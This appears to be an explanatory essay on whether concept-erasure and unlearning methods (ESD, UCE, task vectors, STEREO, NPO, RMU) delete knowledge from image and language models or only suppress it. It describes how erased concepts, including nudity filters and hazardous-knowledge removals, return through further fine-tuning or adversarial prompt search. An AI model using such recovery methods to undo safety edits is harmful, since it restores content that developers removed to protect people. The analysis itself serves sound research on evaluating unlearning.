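# Does erasing a concept from a generative model delete it or only suppress it?

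## What it would mean to delete a concept or only suppress it

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it no longer produces one chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept may be an artist's style, a person's face or a body of hazardous knowledge, and the model may generate images or text. Developers use erasure because retraining from scratch takes too much data and computing for most of them to do it just to remove one concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator, needed about 600 million images and 150,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, according to Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) in *Opt-In Art*.

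Given the prompt "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston", Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a recognisable picture of the actress. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied an erasure method called MACE (mass concept erasure) to the model, and the same prompt stopped producing her. They then trained the edited model further on pictures of other celebrities, chosen at random, and her face came back, an effect they call concept resurgence. The new pictures did not include her, so they can hardly have taught the model what she looks like. The edited model must have retained her likeness even while it failed to draw it.

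This example shows that a model can stop drawing an actress while still containing the concept of her. It is only one picture of one actress, so it doesn't show how often erasure has this result.

### How the models work

A neural network is a long calculation. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. Concept erasure changes weights. A person testing the result usually sees only the output, though someone with access to the model can also read the activations.

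Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's weights and cut it out. A database, by contrast, keeps a record in a particular place, where someone can find and delete it. This difference is why erasing a concept from a model is a research problem.

Stable Diffusion belongs to the family of diffusion models. Training one starts with ruining pictures: as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it, a fixed procedure gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns to run the other way. One step of the ruin is

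$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the picture before the step, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it enters. After enough steps only noise remains. The network trains on these spoiled pictures and their captions, and its task is to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for a prediction, removes some of the predicted noise and repeats, perhaps fifty times.

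A prompt alone steers this process rather loosely, so developers add guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a model to make its predictions both with a description and without one, and then combined the two. In a common notation the combined prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the prompt and $s$ is a number above 1. The difference inside the large brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and $s$ exaggerates the pull. This buys fidelity at the price of variety.

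The formula suggests how a concept could vanish from the output without leaving the model. Suppose an edit makes the network predict the same noise for "Jennifer Aniston" as for no prompt at all. The bracket is then zero, so guidance has no effect. The program still produces a clean picture, but not of her. The formula doesn't show whether the network could still draw her if guided by something other than her name.

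Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about Germany's capital, where "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple procedure in which the program picks the most likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The finished text therefore shows "Berlin" but not the probability of "Bonn". An edit that pushes the probability of "Berlin" just below that of "Bonn" changes the answer, even though it may change very little else.

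### Deletion, suppression and the never-trained model

Deleting a concept means removing the stored information that lets the model produce it, so that the model is no better able to produce the concept than one trained in the same way but without it. Suppression leaves that information in the model, but some addition or redirection keeps it from reaching the output.

A model's failure to draw an erased concept doesn't reliably show whether the concept was deleted or only suppressed. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a diffusion model tends to return a coherent picture even when prompted with a random string such as "asdf hjasfk". So when an erased model answers "image of a dog" with a scene that has no dog in it, the picture could come from a model that never learned the word or from one that can still draw dogs but has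 been steered away from them. Lu and colleagues call this steering guidance-based avoidance. They call the other possibility, in which the model itself becomes unlikely to produce a dog, destruction-based removal.

The comparison also guards against the opposite mistake of taking every return of a concept as proof that the model had kept it. Ren and colleagues built something close to a model never trained on paintings. They trained an image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. A hand check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures found no paintings, though about 70 showed other art, most often sculpture. They then gave the model between 9 and 50 works by each of 17 artists and trained a small add-on for each style. In a study with human judges, its imitations were on a par with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4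 using the same kind of add-on, though Stable Diffusion had been trained on a great deal of art.

If someone erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion, then trained it on twenty of his paintings and found that it could imitate him again, this would reveal little about what the erasure had left behind. The evidence above suggests that a model that had never seen a painting could learn to imitate him about as well from the same training. The Aniston case is stronger evidence that something remained after erasure, because the further training did not include her.

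### Two edits with the same output

A very small network illustrates the difference between deletion and suppression. A concept signal of size 1 reaches the output through a weight of +1, so the output is 1. One developer erases the concept by setting the weight to 0. Another leaves the weight unchanged and adds an inhibitor, a second connection that carries the same signal with a weight of −1.

| | First edit: weight set to 0 | Second edit: inhibitor added |
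|---|---|---|
| Output after the edit | 0 × 1 = 0 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |
| Output with any inhibitor halved | 0 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |

Both edits give 0 for a signal of any size. No prompt can distinguish the two networks, because the inhibitor always cancels the signal exactly, but a change to the network itself can. Halving the inhibitor brings back half of the concept in the second network, while the first stays at 0. Further training on unrelated material could have a similar effect by accidentally weakening the inhibitor. In a real model, the inhibitor may also be less thorough than this one. If it responds only to a person's name, a prompt that describes her without naming her may not trigger it.

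Strictly speaking, the first edit isn't deletion either. It removes only one connection, so the earlier layers still compute the concept signal, and later training would need to restore only a single number. A model never trained on the concept would have no such signal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models with a mathematical argument. How much of a sensitive concept shows in the output depends on the decoder, which turns internal activity into words, while how much remains inside the model depends on the backbone, the layers that produce that activity. Changing the decoder can therefore keep the concept out of the output without changing the backbone.

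Researchers have found inhibitors, neurons with a suppressive effect, in models after unlearning. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) followed the whole process in a small network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the first layer, which does the compression, fixed. They scored how well the output separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Training lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.504. When they restored one number, the bias on B's output (a constant added to the sum before the network sets negative values to zero), the score rose to 0.820. Most of the signal was still intact after training, but the output was just under its threshold.

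They also tried a cruder repair that replaced the suppressed value with its absolute value. The output grew, but more so for inputs that lacked B. A larger output therefore doesn't prove that a concept has returned unless someone also checks cases where the concept should be absent.

The signal was bound to survive this first experiment because the layer that held it could not change. When Samanta and colleagues let that layer train as well, restoring the bias recovered nothing (0.501). Yet a more flexible predictor, trained to find B in the network's internal activity, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Most of the signal was gone, but restoring the bias could not recover what remained, so the result fits neither complete deletion nor the simple inhibitor in the table. The network is tiny and its features are artificial, so large models may not behave the same way,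 but the experiment shows that partial deletion can happen.

### A training example, a fact and a concept

People who ask a developer to make a model forget something may mean a training example, a fact or a concept. A training example is a specific item in the training data, such as a photograph or a sentence giving Susan's phone number. A fact may appear in thousands of examples, or in none. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model trained on text stating that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can then produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which no training text contains. A concept, such as Cubism or Spiderman, is more diffuse than a fact. It is a pattern the model has assembled from many examples and can apply to new ones.

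The never-trained model is easy to define for a single training example, because one can retrain without that example and compare. For a concept, someone first has to decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Removing only the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related would also take out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, so the resulting model would lack far more than Spiderman.

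The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a passable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed images included holiday photos taken at places like Disney World. It is therefore a never-trained model with respect to Disney's pictures, but not with respect to Mickey Mouse. If a test of erasure used it as the standard, the result would depend on which of the two the tester meant.

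Facts also lack sharp boundaries. If a model is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. This example comes from a paper whose main criticism concerns vocabulary.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Machine unlearning, in its original sense, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training. Papers on language models now use the term much more freely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, want the old meaning back. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set (the examples whose influence should go) and $\Theta_S$ the model that results from training on a set $S$. Exact unlearning then requires

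$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\bigr) = \mathcal{L}\bigl(\Theta_{D \setminus F}\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution over models and $D \setminus F$ is everything in $D$ except $F$. The equation compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights. Since hardly anyone can meet this standard with a large model, a looser version asks only that the two distributions lie within some stated distance of each other.

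Yoon and colleagues list five other things that go by the same name: lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal activity on certain topics, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs or outputs without changing the weights. They do not object to any of these as goals, but they argue that each follows from a policy about what the model should say, and that carrying out such a policy successfully is not evidence that the influence of any data has been removed.

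They argue that the loose usage also distorts measurement. Many tests count a model as having forgotten when its answers no longer resemble the correct ones, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model retrained without the forget set might score worse, because it could still infer partly correct answers from the remaining data. TOFU, a test built on fictional authors, includes a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers that use TOFU leave the comparison out. WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, has no forget set.

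Their best argument concerns abilities. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse to solve any problem in that collection but keep all the general skill it gained from the solutions. The retraining standard requires removing that skill too, unless a model trained without the solutions would have had it anyway.

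Not everyone wants to narrow the meaning of "unlearning". *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the whole field and sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. But it also discusses findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it, which makes intention a poor guide to what a method has done. Yoon and colleagues themselves accept a broad term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", as a reasonable compromise, provided that each label has its own standard of proof. They answer the objection that retraining a frontier model is too expensive by saying that researchers can name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim.

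Their definition is an awkward fit for concept erasure, though, because it needs a forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that a fact or a capability may derive from records nobody can identify. The looser version also lets researchers measure distance by behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. The two edited networks in the table behave identically on every prompt, so the distance between them is zero by that measure. Yoon and colleagues do recommend a test that would catch the difference, which is to train both the edited model and the retrained one a little further and see whether the forgotten material returns only in the edited model.

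## How erasure methods change a model

An erasure method either trains a finished model a little further or rewrites some of its weights directly. In both cases, the developer first writes an objective, a formula that scores how far the model is from the wanted behaviour. Most objectives are losses, which training lowers by adjusting the weights in small steps. Because training does nothing except lower the loss, any requirement left out of the loss is met only by chance.

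None of the objectives below mentions a never-trained model, mainly because developers rarely have one. Each puts something easier to measure in its place.

### How a prompt reaches the picture

Several methods work on the part of an image generator where the text comes in. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The network that predicts the noise, called a U-Net, receives them through its cross-attention layers. There two weight matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn an embedding $c$ into a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$, and the layer's output is proportional to

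$$\mathrm{softmax}(q k^T)\, v$$

where softmax converts the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to 1. A word whose key matches a region well contributes more of its value to that region.

Only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net receive the text directly. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt included the word. Self-attention, which relates regions of the picture to each other, helped form the car in both pictures.

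*Erasing Concepts* (Bui, 2025) divides erasure methods into attention-based ones, which change how the text embedding enters the network, and output-based ones. The next two methods are the best known of their respective types. Recent work such as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both as baselines.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

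Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is guidance with the sign reversed. Where ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the prediction, Gandikota and colleagues subtract it, and they do so during training, so that the change ends up in the weights. Let $e_0$ be the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, when there is no prompt, and $e_c$ its prediction for the concept's name. The training target is

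$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; e_0 - \eta\,(e_c - e_0)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $x_t$ for the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ for the concept's name and $\eta$ for a multiplier that sets the strength. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the average squared distance between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \bigl(e_0 - \eta\,(e_c - e_0)\bigr)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

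Suppose that, for one of the thousands of numbers in a noise prediction, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 for "Van Gogh". The concept's direction is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and with a multiplier of 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. With guidance of 7.5, the strength Gandikota and colleagues used in some of their tests, the original model's combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. The edited model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.6 = −4.3, if its unprompted prediction is still 0.2. The prompt now shifts the prediction away from Van Gogh's style by 4.5, the same amount it shifted it towards that style before the edit.

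The method needs no pictures of Van Gogh's work. The model being trained starts generating images from the prompt, and the frozen copy makes both predictions for each unfinished image. Training takes about a thousand small updates and steers the edited model away from what the original model had learned about Van Gogh.

The derivation promises more than the training delivers. Gandikota and colleagues start from the aim

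$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of generating picture $x$, and $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ counts as an example of $c$. This would make pictures of the concept rarer whatever the prompt. The training target, though, has $c$ on its left-hand side. It specifies the prediction for the concept's name and for nothing else. Other predictions depend on the same weights and may well shift, but the loss doesn't measure them.

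ESD comes in two main forms that share this loss. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net and leaves cross-attention alone, although later papers often describe it as tuning the whole network. Because ESD-x leaves the other layers unchanged, whatever they stored about thick brushstrokes and swirling skies is still there, and the edit affects only how the text prompt activates it. With ESD-u, knowing which weights changed isn't enough to tell whether that information was deleted or kept.

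When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' styles lost some of their character, while ESD-x hardly affected them. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. To test the erasure of artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21 before ESD-x was applied and 1.12 after. Other genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, so the scale is rough.

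Raising the multiplier in ESD-u erases more of the concept but does more damage elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues measured both effects for nudity:

| Multiplier $\eta$ | Nudity cases erased | Loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing objects gave mixed results, even for the prompt used in training. A classifier recognised a French horn in 99.6% of the original model's images and 0.4% after erasure. For churches, the figure only fell from 73.8% to 54.2%. When erasure failed, the model tended to draw the building without the crosses, so it had lost an attribute of churches but could still draw one.

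### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with training steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new versions of $W_k$ and $W_v$ in one go, which takes less than a minute. For either matrix the objective is

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\mathrm{old}} c_j\|^2$$

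Here $E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ the list to preserve, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their embeddings, $W^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the original matrix, and $v_i^*$ is the output that concept $i$ should have from now on. To erase an artist's style, they set $v_i^*$ to the old matrix's output for a blander word such as "art". For nudity they use its output for an empty prompt. Because the objective is a sum of squares, it has an exact solution:

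$$W = \bigl(V C_E^T + W^{\mathrm{old}} C_P C_P^T\bigr)\bigl(C_E C_E^T + C_P C_P^T\bigr)^{-1}$$

The columns of $C_E$ and $C_P$ are the embeddings on the two lists, and those of $V$ are the new outputs $v_i^*$. The superscript $T$ turns columns into rows, and $-1$ marks a matrix inverse. That inverse doesn't exist if the two lists leave some directions of the embedding space uncovered, so the version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds a term that guarantees it exists. A common choice is $\lambda\|W - W^{\mathrm{old}}\|^2$, which penalizes change with strength $\lambda$.

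A small example shows what happens to a phrase that is on neither list. Suppose each embedding has three numbers and $W^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the single row (5, 2, 4.9). "Van Gogh" is (1, 0, 0) and "art" is (0, 1, 0), so their outputs are 5 and 2. A phrase that describes his paintings without naming him is (0, 0, 1), with output 4.9. If the edit maps "Van Gogh" to "art", preserves "art" and uses a tiny penalty, the new row is very nearly (2, 2, 4.9). The name now produces nearly the same output as "art", but the description's output is unchanged. Real embeddings overlap, so in practice the edit would also change the description's output, and the change would be larger the closer the description's embedding is to the name's.

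UCE deletes the link between a name and the visual style it refers to. The old output for "Van Gogh" is gone from the edited matrices, which contain no inhibitor suppressing it. But the text encoder still gives "Van Gogh" its own embedding, and the layers that form the picture keep all their weights.

The edit works well at stopping the model from responding to names. In tests on ten kinds of object, erasing one cut the rate at which a classifier recognized it from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, without lowering the rate for the other nine. Gandikota and colleagues could also erase 100 artists at once with little harm to general quality, but when they erased 500, the images stopped matching their prompts. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the edit can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections, so it isn't limited to diffusion models.

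### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Ordinary training lowers the squared error between the noise in a spoiled picture and the network's prediction of it. Gradient ascent puts a minus sign in front and trains on pictures of the concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t, \epsilon, t}\bigl[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2\bigr]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that actually went into the picture and $c$ is now its caption. Each update makes the model worse at drawing the concept.

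ESD stops changing the model once the prediction reaches its target, −0.4 in the example, but gradient ascent has no such stopping point because larger errors in any direction always count as better. If the true noise is 0.8, a prediction of −0.4 has a squared error of 1.44, while a prediction of −10 has a squared error of 116.64 and so counts as an improvement. Someone therefore has to stop the training before it ruins everything else the model can generate. Lu and colleagues, who used 500 generated pictures for each concept, stopped after 60 updates for most concepts and after only 10 for garbage trucks and English Springer spaniels.

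A task vector takes a detour. The developer first trains the model to produce more of the concept, records how the weights moved, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{erased}} = \theta_{\mathrm{pre}} - \alpha\,\tau$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the weights after the extra training, $\tau$ the task vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. If the extra training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, then $\tau$ is 0.2 for that weight. With $\alpha = 1.75$, the value Lu and colleagues used, the edit lowers the weight from its original 1.0 to 0.65.

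Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, favour this approach because the subtraction doesn't depend on any prompt. It doesn't depend on the model's output either, but it assumes that reversing the changes from learning a concept makes the model forget it. This assumption may be wrong because a model that can already draw churches has little to learn from more pictures of churches, so $\tau$ records what extra training changes, which may not be where the concept is stored. The formula also doesn't set $\alpha$, and too large a value damages the rest of the model. Pham and colleagues choose it by collecting many dissimilar inputs that make the model produce the concept, then testing each value of $\alpha$ against all of them.

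### STEREO's search and erase

STEREO uses the failures of one erasure to prepare the next. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, write the problem of its first stage as a contest:

$$\min_\phi \max_{p^*}\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(\mathbb{O}(f_\phi(p^*), c_u) = 1\bigr)$$

where $f_\phi$ is the image generator with weights $\phi$, $p^*$ is an input, $c_u$ is the unwanted concept, and $\mathbb{O}$ is an ideal judge that gives 1 when the picture shows the concept. An erasing step much like ESD's lowers the probability. A search then looks for an input that raises it again, and the next erasing step includes that input. The inputs need not be words, since the search takes place among embeddings. Srivatsan and colleagues had tried the simpler course of erasing a concept along with its synonyms, but a search still recovered churches from the resulting model.

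After several rounds the model resists such searches but draws poorly. So they discard it and keep only the list of inputs. The second stage returns to the original model and erases once, against the whole list. Its target builds on a formula for combining several prompts:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t) = \epsilon(x_t) + \sum_{j} \eta_j\,\bigl(\epsilon(x_t, p_j) - \epsilon(x_t)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over prompts $p_j$, each with a strength $\eta_j$. The strength is negative for inputs that should lose their effect and positive for anchor concepts, which are meant to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

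### Language models

In a language model, the forget set consists of prompts $x$ with continuations $y$, and the model gives each continuation a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent lowers it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the forget set. A logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so this version has no resting point either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model under gradient ascent soon loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse. They trace it to the fact that the push stays just as strong for an example the model can no longer predict.

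Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. Zhang and colleagues took a standard loss for teaching a model to prefer good answers over bad ones and kept only the part about bad answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Let $r$ be the fraction inside the brackets, which shows how far the probability has come down. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. Once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its old value, the multiplier with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.02, and training all but leaves that example alone. As $\beta$ approaches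 zero the fading disappears, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Developers usually add a retain loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in R}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which penalizes poor predictions on the retain set $R$. With this loss, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when the model had to forget half of the fictional authors. Gradient ascent and related methods already struggled when it had to forget a tenth of them.

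Zhang and colleagues define success as behaving like a model retrained without the forget set, and they compare their results with such a model. However, neither loss includes the retrained model. That model would still give a correct answer some probability, because it could infer or guess the answer, whereas NPO's loss is lowest when that probability is zero. Training with NPO may therefore push the probability below the retrained model's level, and nothing in the formula indicates when this happens.

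RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\bigl[\|h_\theta(x) - \kappa u\|^2\bigr] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\bigl[\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^*}(x)\|^2\bigr]$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activity at one chosen layer as the model processes text $x$, $h_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the activity of the frozen original, $u$ is a random direction drawn once at the start, $\kappa$ sets how far along it the activity should go, and $\gamma$ weighs the two parts. On hazardous text the layer learns to produce something meaningless, and on other text it learns to carry on as before. The later layers then have nothing useful to work with.

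Of the language-model losses here, only RMU's applies to internal activations rather than the output, and only at one layer. In the usual set-up, training changes only that layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their weights, so they would still turn the original activations into the original answer if those activations reached them.

### Objectives that stop at a list of prompts

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, argue that concept-erasure methods typically impose a constraint of one kind:

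$$\forall c \in \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{target}}: \quad \mathrm{supp}\bigl(p_\theta(x \mid c)\bigr) \cap \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{target}} = \emptyset$$

$\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{target}}$ is a limited set of prompts, $\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the set of pictures that show the concept, and $\mathrm{supp}(p_\theta(x \mid c))$ is the set of pictures the model can produce from prompt $c$. The constraint requires that no picture the model can produce from a prompt in $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{target}}$ shows the concept. It puts no condition on other prompts or on the weights.

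This describes ESD and UCE well, except that "none" is too strong, since ESD still drew a church more than half the time. STEREO uses a longer and better-chosen list. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU use their training examples in place of a list, though RMU constrains the model's internal activity, while gradient ascent and NPO constrain its predictions. Task vectors are the exception because their formula contains no list.

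Pham and colleagues make the same point about guarantees, and they tested it on a small generator of handwritten digits whose "prompts" were eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 from one copy by training it to produce other digits when given the prompt for 0. From another copy they subtracted a task vector learned without prompts. They then searched a grid of possible prompts for the one most likely to produce a 0. The first copy still had prompts that produced zeros with high probability, while the task vector lowered that probability throughout the grid. Relying on a list of prompts was therefore a real limitation, at least in this toy model.

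Liu and Zhang also propose that a method hasn't genuinely removed a concept if a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, gives the concept a probability above zero. This is closer to a definition than a finding, because it assumes the recovery that an experiment would have to show. It also doesn't define "small", and its threshold of zero is very strict. A generator that starts from random noise can give a vast range of pictures some tiny probability, so even a model never trained on the concept might fail the test. Without a comparison model such as Blank Canvas Diffusion, the test would also count ordinary learning as recovery.

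The constraint implies only that these objectives don't require deletion. Deletion could still happen, because every prompt passes through shared weights, so an edit aimed at one prompt affects others. Gandikota and colleagues tested this effect by applying ESD-x to five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that avoid its name, such as "Parisian Iron Lady". When prompted with the name, which the edits hadn't targeted, the edited models drew the tower in an average of 38 of 100 pictures, down from 79 for the original model.

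Either of the two tiny networks described earlier would satisfy an objective that requires only an output of 0. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights and on which weights can change. Liu and Zhang have stronger evidence from experiments, in which erased concepts returned when they retrained the edited models. *VisualErase* (2026) bases a design rule on the same criticism, saying that robust erasure has to remove the ways the model can produce pictures of the erased concept, rather than only change its response to the original prompt.

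### What the model draws instead

If the loss doesn't show what changed inside the model, the images it generates in place of the concept may give a hint. Lu and colleagues' two models of erasure, avoiding the concept through guidance and destroying its likelihood, predict different replacement images.

A guided picture depends on how likely the model is to produce a picture of that kind at all and on the direction in which the prompt steers generation. Avoidance interferes with the steering but leaves pictures of dogs as likely as before. The prompt "dog" should then give varied pictures, much like those the model makes with no prompt. Destruction makes pictures of dogs unlikely but leaves the steering intact. The prompt still steers generation towards dogs, but generation can't reach them and should settle on a similar kind of picture that is still likely, almost always the same one.

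Lu and colleagues tracked how the replacement pictures changed as erasure grew stronger. For each concept, they generated 25 pictures at each of several strengths and converted them into embeddings with CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a common space. They measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original concept. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew more or less steadily, and the pictures often converged on one consistent substitute. Under ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance grew and then levelled off, and the pictures were varied and resembled those generated without a prompt. The gradient ascent and task vector results fit the predictions for destruction, and the ESD results fit those for avoidance.

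Inferring the mechanism from the images is less reliable than the match suggests. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. For example, if a developer uses UCE to map "Van Gogh" to "art", the edit itself specifies a uniform result, though Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an empty target. The curves' shapes are also hard to compare because "strength" means different things for different methods. Doubling $\alpha$ in a task vector has no exact counterpart in ESD.

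When the prompt simply names the erased concept, the methods are hard to tell apart, though their side effects differ a good deal. Lu and colleagues used a classifier to check how often pictures showed the object in the prompt:

| Method | Erased object recognised | Unrelated objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
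| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |

They link the greater damage in the top rows to destruction, which would plausibly affect neighbouring concepts too. That is a reasonable guess, but a model that has become worse at drawing in general will also draw fewer dogs, whether or not it has lost anything specific to dogs. The methods also don't divide cleanly into the two types, because in Lu and colleagues' recovery tests, task vectors and STEREO behaved like destruction under some conditions and like avoidance under others.

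Neither pattern shows that a concept has been deleted. Varied replacements fit a never-trained model as well as they fit avoidance, since such a model would treat the word "dog" like a random string. A consistent substitute close to the concept, if anything, suggests that something remains, because the prompt still steers the model towards images similar to dogs. Destruction in Lu and colleagues' sense can therefore make a concept very hard to produce without deleting it.

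## Why extinguished fears return in animals

Researchers who study animal learning have long faced a similar problem. When a behaviour disappears, they have to find out whether the memory behind it has gone too. In extinction, a learned response fades when its cue keeps appearing without the expected outcome. *Rethinking Extinction* (Joseph Dunsmoor, Yael Niv and others, 2015) recounts that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov argued in 1927 that extinction disrupts a response without destroying it, because the response tends to come back after a rest. Most researchers still agree, although some experiments suggest that extinction can also erode the original memory.

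### From the first tone to the last test

At the start of a typical experiment, a rat in a small box hears a tone and then gets a brief shock to the feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, stopping all movement except breathing. The experimenter uses how long the rat freezes as a measure of fear. Some laboratories instead train the rat to press a lever for food and measure how much the tone interrupts the pressing.

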